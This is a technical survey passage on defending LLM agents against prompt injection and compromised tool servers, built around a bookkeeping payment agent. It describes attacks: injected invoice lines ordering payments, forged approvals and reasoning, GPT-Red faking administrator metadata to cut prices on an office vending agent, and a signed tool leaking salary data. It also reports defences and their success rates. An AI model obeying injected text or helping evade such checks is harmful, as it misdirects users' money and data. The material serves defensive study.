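An encrypted connection shows that the harness reached the address it asked for, but not whether the firm allows that server to supply tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a procedure for checking this permission, which Metere's company, Enclawed, includes in its agent software.

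The operator begins with a trust root, a list of public keys that states how sensitive a server each key may vouch for. The harness locks this list at startup, so an instruction injected later can't add a key. The server publishes a short signed document giving its identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The harness then makes these checks and refuses the server at the first failure:

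1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The trust root allows this key to vouch for the claimed clearance.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The server's clearance $s$ is at least the required level $r$, so that $\text{rank}(s) \ge \text{rank}(r)$.
8. If the document lists host names, the server's own host is among them.

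The check on the key's authority stops a minor signer from approving a server for secret data. The check on host names stops an attacker from reusing a genuine document on another site. An earlier version lacked the host-name check, which was added after Metere's tests exposed the gap.

For each admitted server, the operator also lists the tools the agent may use, and the harness blocks calls to any other tool before they reach the server. For the payment agent, the list for the records server would include the account lookup but not a tool that edits accounts. If an invoice contained an instruction to update the supplier's bank details, the harness would block the edit even if the model tried to follow the instruction.

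Each admission decision and each refused tool call goes into an audit log. Each entry depends on the previous one, as in PoEM's ledger. In this log, the link is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.

In Metere's tests, the harness refused all 27,025 tool names that a language model had invented to get past the list of allowed tools, and all 14,378 forged documents. These results mostly follow from exact name matching and sound signatures, so they are better evidence that the code is correct than that it would resist a skilled attacker.

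A more practical problem is that public servers don't yet publish these documents. Enclawed built the system to use Google's Gmail server, but even there it relies on its own signed connector and skips the document check. The system also has no quick way to revoke a document if a signing key leaks. Metere says the system doesn't control what an admitted server does within its allowed tools. If an attacker takes over the lookup server, its clearance is still valid and the lookup tool is still on the list, so the false account number passes every check.

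### Checking that an approved tool is still the same tool

Because a list of approved tool names doesn't show whether a tool has changed since approval, the harness can store a hash of each tool's definition and ask for a new approval when the hash changes. This check would have caught the fact-of-the-day tool whose description was changed to steal WhatsApp messages, but it would miss a change in a tool's behaviour that leaves its definition the same.

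Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, therefore identify a tool by its responses. At admission, ProbeID sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores what comes back. Before a later use, it repeats a secret random sample of $m$ inputs and calculates the average difference

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(f(x_i),\, f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the new response, $f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$ is the stored one, and $d$ runs from 0 for a match to 1. It ignores fields that always vary, such as timestamps. If the average exceeds a threshold, ProbeID rejects the tool.

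Unannounced changes seem to be fairly common. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks, and seven changed their responses while keeping the same version number. These changes were not necessarily malicious. In an agent test with deliberately altered tools, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. The completion rate was the same with or without ProbeID, so an operator who tracked only that rate would have missed both the attack and the improvement.

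The method finds only differences that its test inputs trigger. Two altered tools passed every time because no stored input triggered the altered behavior. The method also can't detect a tool that answers correctly but secretly copies the data elsewhere.

Suppose the payment firm has 100 suppliers and an attacker has altered the lookup for four of them. If the harness tests 20 suppliers at random, the chance of missing all four is

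$$\frac{80 \cdot 79 \cdot 78 \cdot 77}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97} \approx 0.40$$

The firm would do better to check the one supplier it is about to pay against its separate list.

### Signed manifests and receipts

A harness can also keep a signed record of each call. A manifest describes the call before it runs, and a receipt records what the call returned.

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, write a manifest as

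$$M = (M_u, M_m, \tau)$$

where $M_u$ holds the request as the user would see it, $M_m$ holds details such as the tool and the permitted scope, and $\tau$ is the time. The harness puts the fields into a fixed order and format, so that the same request always produces the same bytes. It then applies a set of rules: the required fields must be present, policy must permit the tool and scope, the request must be recent, and $M_u$ must agree with $M_m$. If any rule fails, the harness doesn't sign the manifest and the call doesn't run. If all of them hold, the harness signs the manifest, verifies the signature just before the call and adds an entry to a log that nobody can quietly rewrite.

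The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, repeated or forbidden manifests, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds. The rejection rate is a little disappointing for fixed rules, since up to 13 bad manifests in 1,000 may have passed. For payments, a time limit alone isn't enough, because an attacker could repeat a valid order before it expires. The harness should also refuse any request number it has already used.

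A manifest shows that a call was authorized and that nobody altered it before it ran. If the model has already read the attacker's account number, the harness will sign a valid manifest for a payment to the attacker.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes receipts for the other end of the call. The harness runs the tool and computes

$$r = \text{HMAC}_k\big(\text{id} \,\|\, \text{tool name} \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, t\big)$$

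with a secret key $k$ that the model never sees. $H(x)$ and $H(y)$ are hashes of the tool's input and output, and $t$ is the time. The input hash matters because it ties the answer to the question. Without it, an attacker who is also one of the firm's suppliers could take the genuine record of their own account and present it as the answer for somebody else.

Basu designed receipts to catch models that invent results. In a test with 1,800 scenarios, the system detected 91% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. When it marked a response as fully verified, the response was correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from tools that returned wrong data with valid receipts.

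Who signs also matters. In Basu's system, the harness signs after the result arrives. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves signing to a separate process, whose interface offers no way to sign the model's prose or untrusted tool text. It uses public-key signatures, so an auditor can verify a receipt without being able to forge one. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), the tool's server attaches a signed field to each result before sending it.

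Suppose the supplier's real account ends in 4417 and the attacker's ends in 9023. In the table, the harness accepts only signed results, and a server's signature covers the request, the result and the time.

| What happens | Does a harness receipt reveal it? | Does a server signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a lookup that never ran | Yes | Yes |
| An email contains a fake lookup result ending in 9023 | Yes | Yes |
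| Someone changes 4417 to 9023 in the stored result | Yes | Yes |
| A relay between the server and the harness changes the number | No | Yes |
| The lookup server itself returns 9023 | No | No |
| Someone has changed the firm's own records to 9023 | No | No |

If a relay sits between the harness and the model, the harness still holds a receipt for 4417. It can therefore detect that the model has requested a payment to 9023, but only if it compares the two before paying.

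In the last two rows every signature is genuine. A signature shows who sent a value and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the value is true. A log full of valid receipts might make the fraud harder to find, because an investigator could take "verified" to mean "correct".

### What signed tools can still do

Signing a tool's code has the same limit. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues demonstrated this by writing a tool that correctly reads text from scanned documents. The publisher's signature covered all of the tool's code, including a hidden routine that kept data from earlier calls. In one call, the tool received a confidential salary sheet. In a later call, it had to send an invoice to an outside text-recognition service, and it added the salary data to that request. The service was approved to receive invoices but not salary data.

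The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls which files and internet addresses a tool can use. In its strongest configuration, MCPGuard blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial. All seven configurations missed the hidden salary data in every trial. Each configuration had only three trials, but a wider test gave the same pattern. Among 91 variants of the attack, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

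Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which limits the data a tool receives. The harness keeps a clean copy of the running tool that never receives user data. For each call, it creates new copies from the clean one, gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive, and destroys them after the call. If a call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet, one copy gets the invoice alone, and only that copy can contact the text-recognition service. The hidden routine still runs in that copy but has no salary data to add. A second copy gets both documents and returns its result to the agent. A tool can save data for later calls only in storage that the harness controls, and a later copy receives that data only if its destination may receive it.

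No leaks were detected in 153 attack runs with germline execution, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs with weaker defences. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The guarantee holds only if the data is labelled correctly and the copies can't communicate, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. It also covers only disclosure, so a lookup tool could run in a perfectly isolated copy and still return the attacker's account number.

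### Screening the content that tools return

The remaining decision is whether to let a particular result into the context. A detector is usually a small classifier that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection, and the harness blocks the text if that estimate is too high. The detector can err by letting an attack reach the model or by blocking legitimate work. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting a single combined performance score on examples similar to the training data, because it gives little indication of how often the detector will block harmless text unlike that data.

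*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on harmless tool outputs. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of clean outputs from AgentDojo and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard, another detector, would have stopped 59.8%. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. Other detectors raised far fewer false alarms on the AgentDojo outputs, and Horizon-Labs raised none.

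These errors add up because an agent reads several outputs per task. If a detector wrongly flags each output independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ outputs is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.301$ and the payment agent's three outputs (the email, the lookup and the receipt), the chance is 66%.

Detectors also miss attacks for reasons unrelated to the attack's wording. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on the same web pages in different formats. Converting a page to Markdown kept the whole injection but lowered the detection rate by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three subtler kinds of attack, and by 4 points for attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions. The study also asked models to do a task on each page and, in a separate test, to judge whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an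 injection, the same model had flagged that injection in the separate test.

A relevance filter asks whether text helps with the user's task instead of whether it looks malicious. ATrust, which Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, introduced in November 2026, starts with a trusted set $\mathcal{E}_0$ that contains only the user's request. It handles each tool output $o_t$ in four steps:

1. A small trained model splits the output into pieces that each hold a complete item of information.
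2. It marks each piece as related or unrelated to the task, given the trusted set so far, the tool and its arguments.
3. It condenses the related pieces, for example by removing greetings, into a set of new items $\Delta\mathcal{E}_t$.
4. It adds them to the trusted set, $\mathcal{E}_t = \text{Append}(\mathcal{E}_{t-1}, \Delta\mathcal{E}_t)$, which guides the agent's next action.

Zhang and Lu tested it on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which outside content often contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. Attack success is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieved their goal, and utility is the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.

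| Defence | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, utility | AgentDyn, attack success | AgentDyn, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 61.3% | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| PIGuard | 1.2% | 18.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 1.2% | 66.8% | 4.4% | 61.1% |

On AgentDyn, PIGuard and PromptArmor, which both look for malicious text, stopped most attacks but made the agent almost useless. ATrust let slightly more attacks through but kept the agent working. It used 9% to 16% more tokens than an undefended agent. Results varied by model. With GPT-4o-mini, ATrust somewhat reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

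ATrust's protection depended heavily on the filter's training. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 50.2% of the time without a defence and 3.6% with ATrust. When Zhang and Lu replaced the trained filter with a much larger general-purpose model, the rate was 35.1%, presumably because injections fooled that model too. The rate was 14.0% when ATrust judged every output against only the original request, without the growing trusted set.

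ATrust was also less effective against attackers who knew about it. An automated method for improving the injections raised their success rate from 3.6% to 8.3%, and a handwritten claim that the sources were trusted and useful raised it to 12.1%. Both rates are well below 50.2%, but they come from only two attempts, and researchers who tailored attacks to twelve other published defences got past most of them.

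ATrust assumes honest tools, which is the larger problem for the payment agent. The task needs an account number, so a relevance filter would probably keep a false one from the lookup. The forged approval in the invoice email is also highly relevant to the payment. Once the filter accepts the approval, it joins the trusted set and affects which later text looks relevant. The filter is most likely to help with the invoice line that orders a second payment, but even that line might pass because it concerns the right supplier and the right kind of transaction.

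Filters are still worth having as one layer among several. If 12.1% of tailored attacks get past ATrust and a separate payment check stops 90% of those, about 1.2% would succeed, compared with 10% with the payment check alone. This assumes the two defences fail independently, which is doubtful for a forged approval that could mislead both. Checking payments against the separate supplier list would complement the filter better than a second language model would, because persuasive text can't change the list.

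The firm also has to decide what happens after the filter checks an email. Holding a suspicious invoice for the bookkeeper is safer than silently deleting it, because a false alarm then takes a minute to clear up instead of causing a missed payment. An email that passes the filter shouldn't gain any authority, so the harness should still treat its text as written by a stranger.

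## Labelling text with its origin

Labelling an email's text with its origin is one way to keep the email from gaining authority after it passes the filter. The labels range from a pair of tags around the email to changes inside the neural network. Unlike labels that ordinary code enforces, all of these depend on how the model responds to them.

### Delimiters, reminders and spotlighting

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters, such as opening and closing tags around each tool output. Developers often add a reminder to ignore any instructions between the tags, or put the untrusted text between two reminders, an arrangement called a sandwich.

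*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) combines tags with reminders. Each tag carries a short hash that depends on details such as the text's origin and content, so the harness can reject altered text. But a model has no practical way to verify a hash as it reads, so its protection comes from its general tendency to follow reminders. Neelou and colleagues warn that small models may not reason well enough to apply the rules.

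Origin tags work only if the model habitually declines to act on the text inside them, so an attacker has to defeat only that habit. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection that poses as urgent data the model is supposed to pass on. The model acts on the injected text even though the tags are intact.

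In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) tried several of these methods on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The table gives the share of injected examples in which the model's output followed the injection. SEP covers many kinds of task, PI-Attack has classification tasks such as spotting spam, and Math-Tutor has maths problems.

| Method | SEP | PI-Attack | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
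| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| Reminder | 30.9% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Sandwich | 25.5% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Random strings around the text | 15.8% | 2.1% | 26.6% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 4.1% |

Most methods helped on most tests, but two of them did worse than no defence on the maths problems.

Spotlighting, proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text throughout, either by putting a special character between the words (datamarking) or by converting the whole text into another format, such as Base64 (encoding). The developer then states in the prompt that text in this form is only data. This improves on delimiters because an attacker can't escape the marking by forging a closing tag. But the model can still follow an instruction in the marked text, because it has to understand the text to do a task such as summarizing an email.

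He et al. tested seven defences, including spotlighting and sandwiching, and found that the average worst-case attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Spotlighting and sandwiching are still useful as low-overhead extra layers.

### Ranked roles

The next idea was to train the model to respect the origin of text instead of explaining the rule in every prompt. This training, called an instruction hierarchy, teaches the model to follow the ranking of roles. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the first version, from 2024, had three levels and used synthetic conflicts to train GPT-3.5. The 2026 paper extends the idea to five levels. The input needs only the usual role markers.

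OpenAI's recent training set for this is *IH-Challenge* (2026). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes each example as having a rule in a high-ranking message and an empty slot in a lower-ranking one. An attacker fills the slot with text meant to make the model break the rule.

Ordinary training data also teach models to trust high-ranking roles, even without special training. In these data, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes, the model usually obeys the text in those roles.

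An attacker can try to make a model treat text as coming from a higher-ranked role, as in the role-confusion experiments, or word an instruction so that it doesn't seem to conflict with any other. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which proprietary models failed to follow the ranking of roles. Despite substantial training to follow it, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the forged-reasoning attacks in one of OpenAI's harder tests.

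A few fixed ranks are also too coarse for an agent, which may read a trusted database and a stranger's email under the same tool role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a privilege value $v$ to any span of text $I$. A function $f(I, v)$ writes the value into markers around the span, and the prompt begins with a rule for which value takes precedence. If the bookkeeper forwards an email with a note on top, the note and the email can have different values. But these markers are plain text, so the harness would have to remove any that a stranger had typed.

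### Training on separated inputs

StruQ, SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign use a simpler division between a trusted request and untrusted data. StruQ reserved a separate message type for the data and fine-tuned the model to ignore instructions inside it. SecAlign trained the model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, explain how Meta-SecAlign builds each training example:

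1. It takes a request and its data from a public dataset. The original model's answer to this clean input, $x_{\text{clean}}$, becomes the good answer $y_w$.
2. It inserts an unrelated request at the beginning or end of the data, which produces the injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$.
3. The original model's answer to the unrelated request becomes the bad answer $y_l$.

Training then compares how likely each answer $y$ is under the new model and under the original:

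$$R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})}$$

It minimizes the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the model to the original, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model.

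The software that assembles the input keeps text within its message type, so the attacker has to overcome what the model learned in training. He et al. found that an injection written as a first-person account of work already under way could do so, because it didn't resemble any of the training examples. On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign kept the success rate of fixed injections on the SEP benchmark to 2.9%, but attackers who could revise their text succeeded on more than 90% of examples.

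Chen and colleagues blame weak training attacks and a flaw in the formula. The formula keeps the new model close to the original model's behaviour on injected input, but the original often follows the injection. Their replacement, SecPO, changes $\pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})$ to $\pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$ in the denominator of $R(y)$. An ideal model would answer an injected input as if the injection weren't there, so SecPO uses the clean input, which is available during training, as the reference. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, made by another model that improves each injection over 30 rounds and tries eight versions per round.

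The same Qwen model resisted attacks much better with SecPO training. On AgentDojo, attackers with 800 tries per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Of 1,838 fixed attacks from another agent benchmark, 50.8% succeeded without a defence, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

In 481 of those fixed attacks, the injection closely resembled the user's task. In one, the user wanted a diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible wrong one. Against SecPO, 12.3% of these attacks succeeded. This result is the most relevant to the payment agent, because an invoice line ordering a second payment is similarly close to what the bookkeeper asked for.

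### Origin inside the model

Instructional segment embedding, also from 2024, adds a learned vector for the role to each token's vector. The five-level hierarchy study found that this method mainly changed how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts. Zhang and colleagues add a similar vector but also change how the model uses the text.

Their harness gives each token a ring number. Ring 0 is the operator's instructions, ring 1 the model's own output, ring 2 the user's words and other trusted content, and ring 3 untrusted outside content. The harness assigns rings by source and doesn't inspect the text. For token $t_i$ in ring $r_i$, the input vector is

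$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{E}_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\,\mathbf{E}_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

$\mathbf{E}_{\text{tok}}$ is the usual table of token vectors, and $\mathbf{E}_{\text{org}}$ holds one learned vector per ring. The network then rescales the sum, which could make the origin signal too weak to matter, so it also learns the multiplier $\alpha$.

Origin enters again through attention, the operation by which each position in the text draws information from earlier positions. The score that determines how much position $i$ draws from position $j$ becomes

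$$a_{ij} = s_{ij} + B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The first term, $s_{ij}$, is the standard attention score, which measures how well the contents of the two positions match. $B$ is a learned table of 16 numbers that all layers share. At the start of the second training stage, the entries of $B$ are $-\delta$ where the model's or user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and zero elsewhere.

Attention exponentiates the scores, so subtracting $\delta$ multiplies an untrusted token's weight by $e^{-\delta}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues don't publish $\delta$, but a value of 5 would cut that weight to about 0.7% of what it was. An attacker can't change an email's ring through the text of the email.

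Training has two stages. The model first trains on 105,000 ordinary examples with ring numbers, including conversations, maths and code, to adapt it to the new signals. Extra penalties push the system and user vectors to point in different directions and the system vector to be longer. The model then trains on 60,200 further examples, of which 24,079 contain an injection. The correct answer always ignores the injection.

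The table gives attack success on PI-Attack, which was not in the training data. "Fine-tuning only" means the same kind of training without the origin components. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the origin-aware model's answers to the original model's on ordinary requests, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | With origin signals | Answer preferred |
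|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 33.79% | 13.90% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

On examples similar to the training data, both kinds of training kept attack success below 1%, so the origin signals helped mainly with unfamiliar attacks. The advantage over SecAlign was smaller. On Llama-3-8B, SecAlign also held attack success to 0% on PI-Attack and Math-Tutor, and did worse only on a small third dataset (6.9%, compared with 0% for the origin-aware model). Two attacks optimized with full access to the origin-aware model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, but neither was the search-based kind that broke Meta-SecAlign.

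Most of the protection comes from the attention table. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the trained Llama model, attack success on SEP rose to 72%, more than twice the original model's rate. Fine-tuning without any origin components had kept attack success to 0.8%, so the trained model evidently came to depend on the table. Skipping the first training stage barely affected security, but the judge then preferred the model's answers only 28.7% of the time.

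The main limitation is that the model suppresses everything in ring 3, including legitimate content. In the second training stage, only the injected words are in ring 3, while the document around them is in ring 2. A harness reading a real invoice can't tell which words were injected, and if it could, it would delete them. If it puts the whole invoice in ring 3, the payment agent may no longer be able to read the amount due.

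The near-zero figures therefore show that a model can learn to ignore text the harness has marked to be ignored. This is useful, but reading an untrusted email safely requires much more. Zhang and colleagues suggest using more rings, or suppressing mixed sources less strongly and adding a detector. Their tests were also limited to models of at most 8 billion parameters doing question answering, classification and maths, and did not include agents calling tools.

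### Training against automated attackers

The other way to make a model respect labels is to train it against an opponent that keeps improving. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company described using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, to find weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. One round works like this:

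1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a goal such as stealing a password, and one place the attacker may edit, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by using the wrong format.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
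5. Both models update on the results.

GPT-Red began with crude commands and later discovered forged reasoning independently of Ye and colleagues. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by inventing metadata that made its message look like an administrator's. It also achieved its other two goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

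OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the forged-reasoning attacks that had nearly always fooled GPT-5.1. It also resisted every human-written attack in a test set from a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On attacks and task types kept out of training, GPT-5.6 defended itself successfully between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

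Training a model on more attack examples doesn't always make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They used two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

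| Training attacks from | Successful attacks collected | Tasks hijacked by the worst unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The researchers think that the tools kept reusing a few tricks. Both tools check for variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could pass its check by changing capital letters. A model trained on thousands of rewordings may learn to resist those tricks but few others.

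The evidence is suggestive but limited. A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be partly due to chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The experiment also compared two tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having more examples.

An earlier experiment by He and colleagues, from the same three universities, comes closer to isolating it. When they added RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of fixed training attacks, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. But across all the unfamiliar fixed attacks, 19.6% succeeded against the retrained model, compared with 33.3% against the undefended one. Poorly varied training can therefore make a model more vulnerable to particular attacks while being no worse overall than no training.

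The November team's remedy, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more clean tasks than before (64.95%, up from 61.86%). *AutoPI* (2026), another automated attacker, also reports variety of technique alongside the success rate.

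### How much a learned habit is worth

In *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of the project, OpenAI states that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Critics reply that good results on such tests don't guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone teaches a model to resist particular attack patterns but doesn't fix the underlying confusion between sources. Narisetty and colleagues claim more broadly that no separation inside the model can be enforced. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), even the most robust model resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker had the largest budget.

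Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. OpenAI's figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, while SecPO's 8.8% is the share of tasks that an attacker broke at least once in 800 tries. A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over time. If each malicious email independently had a 1% chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 100 emails would be $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may reject the same trick every time, but an attacker can also copy a trick that works.

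The critics are right that these results don't put a limit on the bookkeeper's losses. The improvements are still large enough to matter when choosing a model. Most firms can get them only through that choice, because a firm that uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it. The firm can still add delimiters and assign roles correctly itself.

### False values and wrong labels

None of this training helps when the account lookup returns the attacker's number, because the label is correct and the number isn't an instruction. SecPO trains the model to answer an injected input as it would answer the clean one, which it can do by ignoring the added words. A substituted result doesn't contain the true number, so the model can't recover it by ignoring text. With ring numbers, putting the lookup in ring 3 would suppress both true and false numbers, and putting it in ring 2 would let both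 through.

GPT-Red's image tasks avoid the problem by requiring the attacker's replacement image to keep the facts and values that the user's task needs. This makes sense for training a model to ignore planted instructions, but a good score on those tasks is not evidence that the model would catch a false account number.

A wrong label can be worse than none, because a model trained well on the instruction hierarchy has been taught to obey a stranger's text if the harness puts it under the system role. This mislabelling happens in practice, for example when Claude Code puts outsiders' commit messages there. *When Context Gets Root* therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

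Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time with the right label and 90% of the time with a trusted label, and the harness mislabels 5% of attack texts. The overall success rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 5.45\%$$

Most of that comes from the mislabelled texts. Even if training stopped every correctly labelled attack, the total would only fall to 4.5%, while halving the labelling errors would reduce it to about 3.2%.

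Some labels are hard to assign correctly. Chen and colleagues assume that someone tells the agent which inputs to trust, and they give an email from a person the user knows as an example. Trusting such emails would be dangerous for the payment agent, because a thief who breaks into the supplier's mailbox can send invoices from the usual address. The bookkeeper might also paste a supplier's email into a request, and the harness would then deliver the supplier's words under the user role.

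Labelling trusted text as untrusted makes the agent less useful. If the harness labels everything the bookkeeper pastes as untrusted data, the agent may ignore payment instructions that the bookkeeper wrote in another program. A separate box for pasted material would let the bookkeeper show which words are their own, but only if they used it every time.

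## Separating data from instructions in the system's design

Delimiters, ranked roles and training all leave the final decision to the model. Other designs assume that a model reading a stranger's email may well obey it, so they set up the surrounding software so that this can't change which tools run. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the underlying principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

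### One model plans and another reads

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the agent's work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can't call any tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes results between them.

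Suppose the quarantined model finds the amount due in an invoice. The orchestrator stores the number under a name such as AMOUNT and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then request a payment of AMOUNT, and the orchestrator fills in the number when it makes the call. Even if an instruction in the invoice took over the quarantined model completely, the worst result would be a wrong number stored as AMOUNT.

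A simpler version works for some jobs. For an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each file to a separate model that may only answer whether the file contains an invoice. A malicious file can still cause its model to misclassify it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by writing a real invoice. The file can't affect how the other models judge the other files.

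The agent can also fix its list of tool calls before it reads anything. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans one calendar call and one email call, and an injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. The injection can still change the body of the email, because the plan fixes which actions the agent takes but not the data it passes from one call to the next.

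### CaMeL and the payment plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two models with a fixed plan and then also controls the values. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, and Narisetty and colleagues describe its main parts, which fit together like this:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short computer program before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model never sees the values that the program produces, so nothing in them can change the program.
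3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, it calls the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, called a capability, that states where the value came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records on the arguments with a policy written for that tool. If the policy doesn't allow the call, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

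Suppose the bookkeeper's supplier is called Harlow. The program for paying its latest invoice could be four lines long:

```
email   = read_latest_invoice_email(sender = "Harlow")
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email, output = number)
account = look_up_account("Harlow")
send_payment(to = account, amount = amount)
```

The name "Harlow" comes from the bookkeeper, the email and the amount come from an outside sender, and the account comes from the firm's records. Suppose also that the firm's payment policy requires the account to come from its own records and allows an invoice to set the amount up to $5,000. The bookkeeper must confirm any larger amount.

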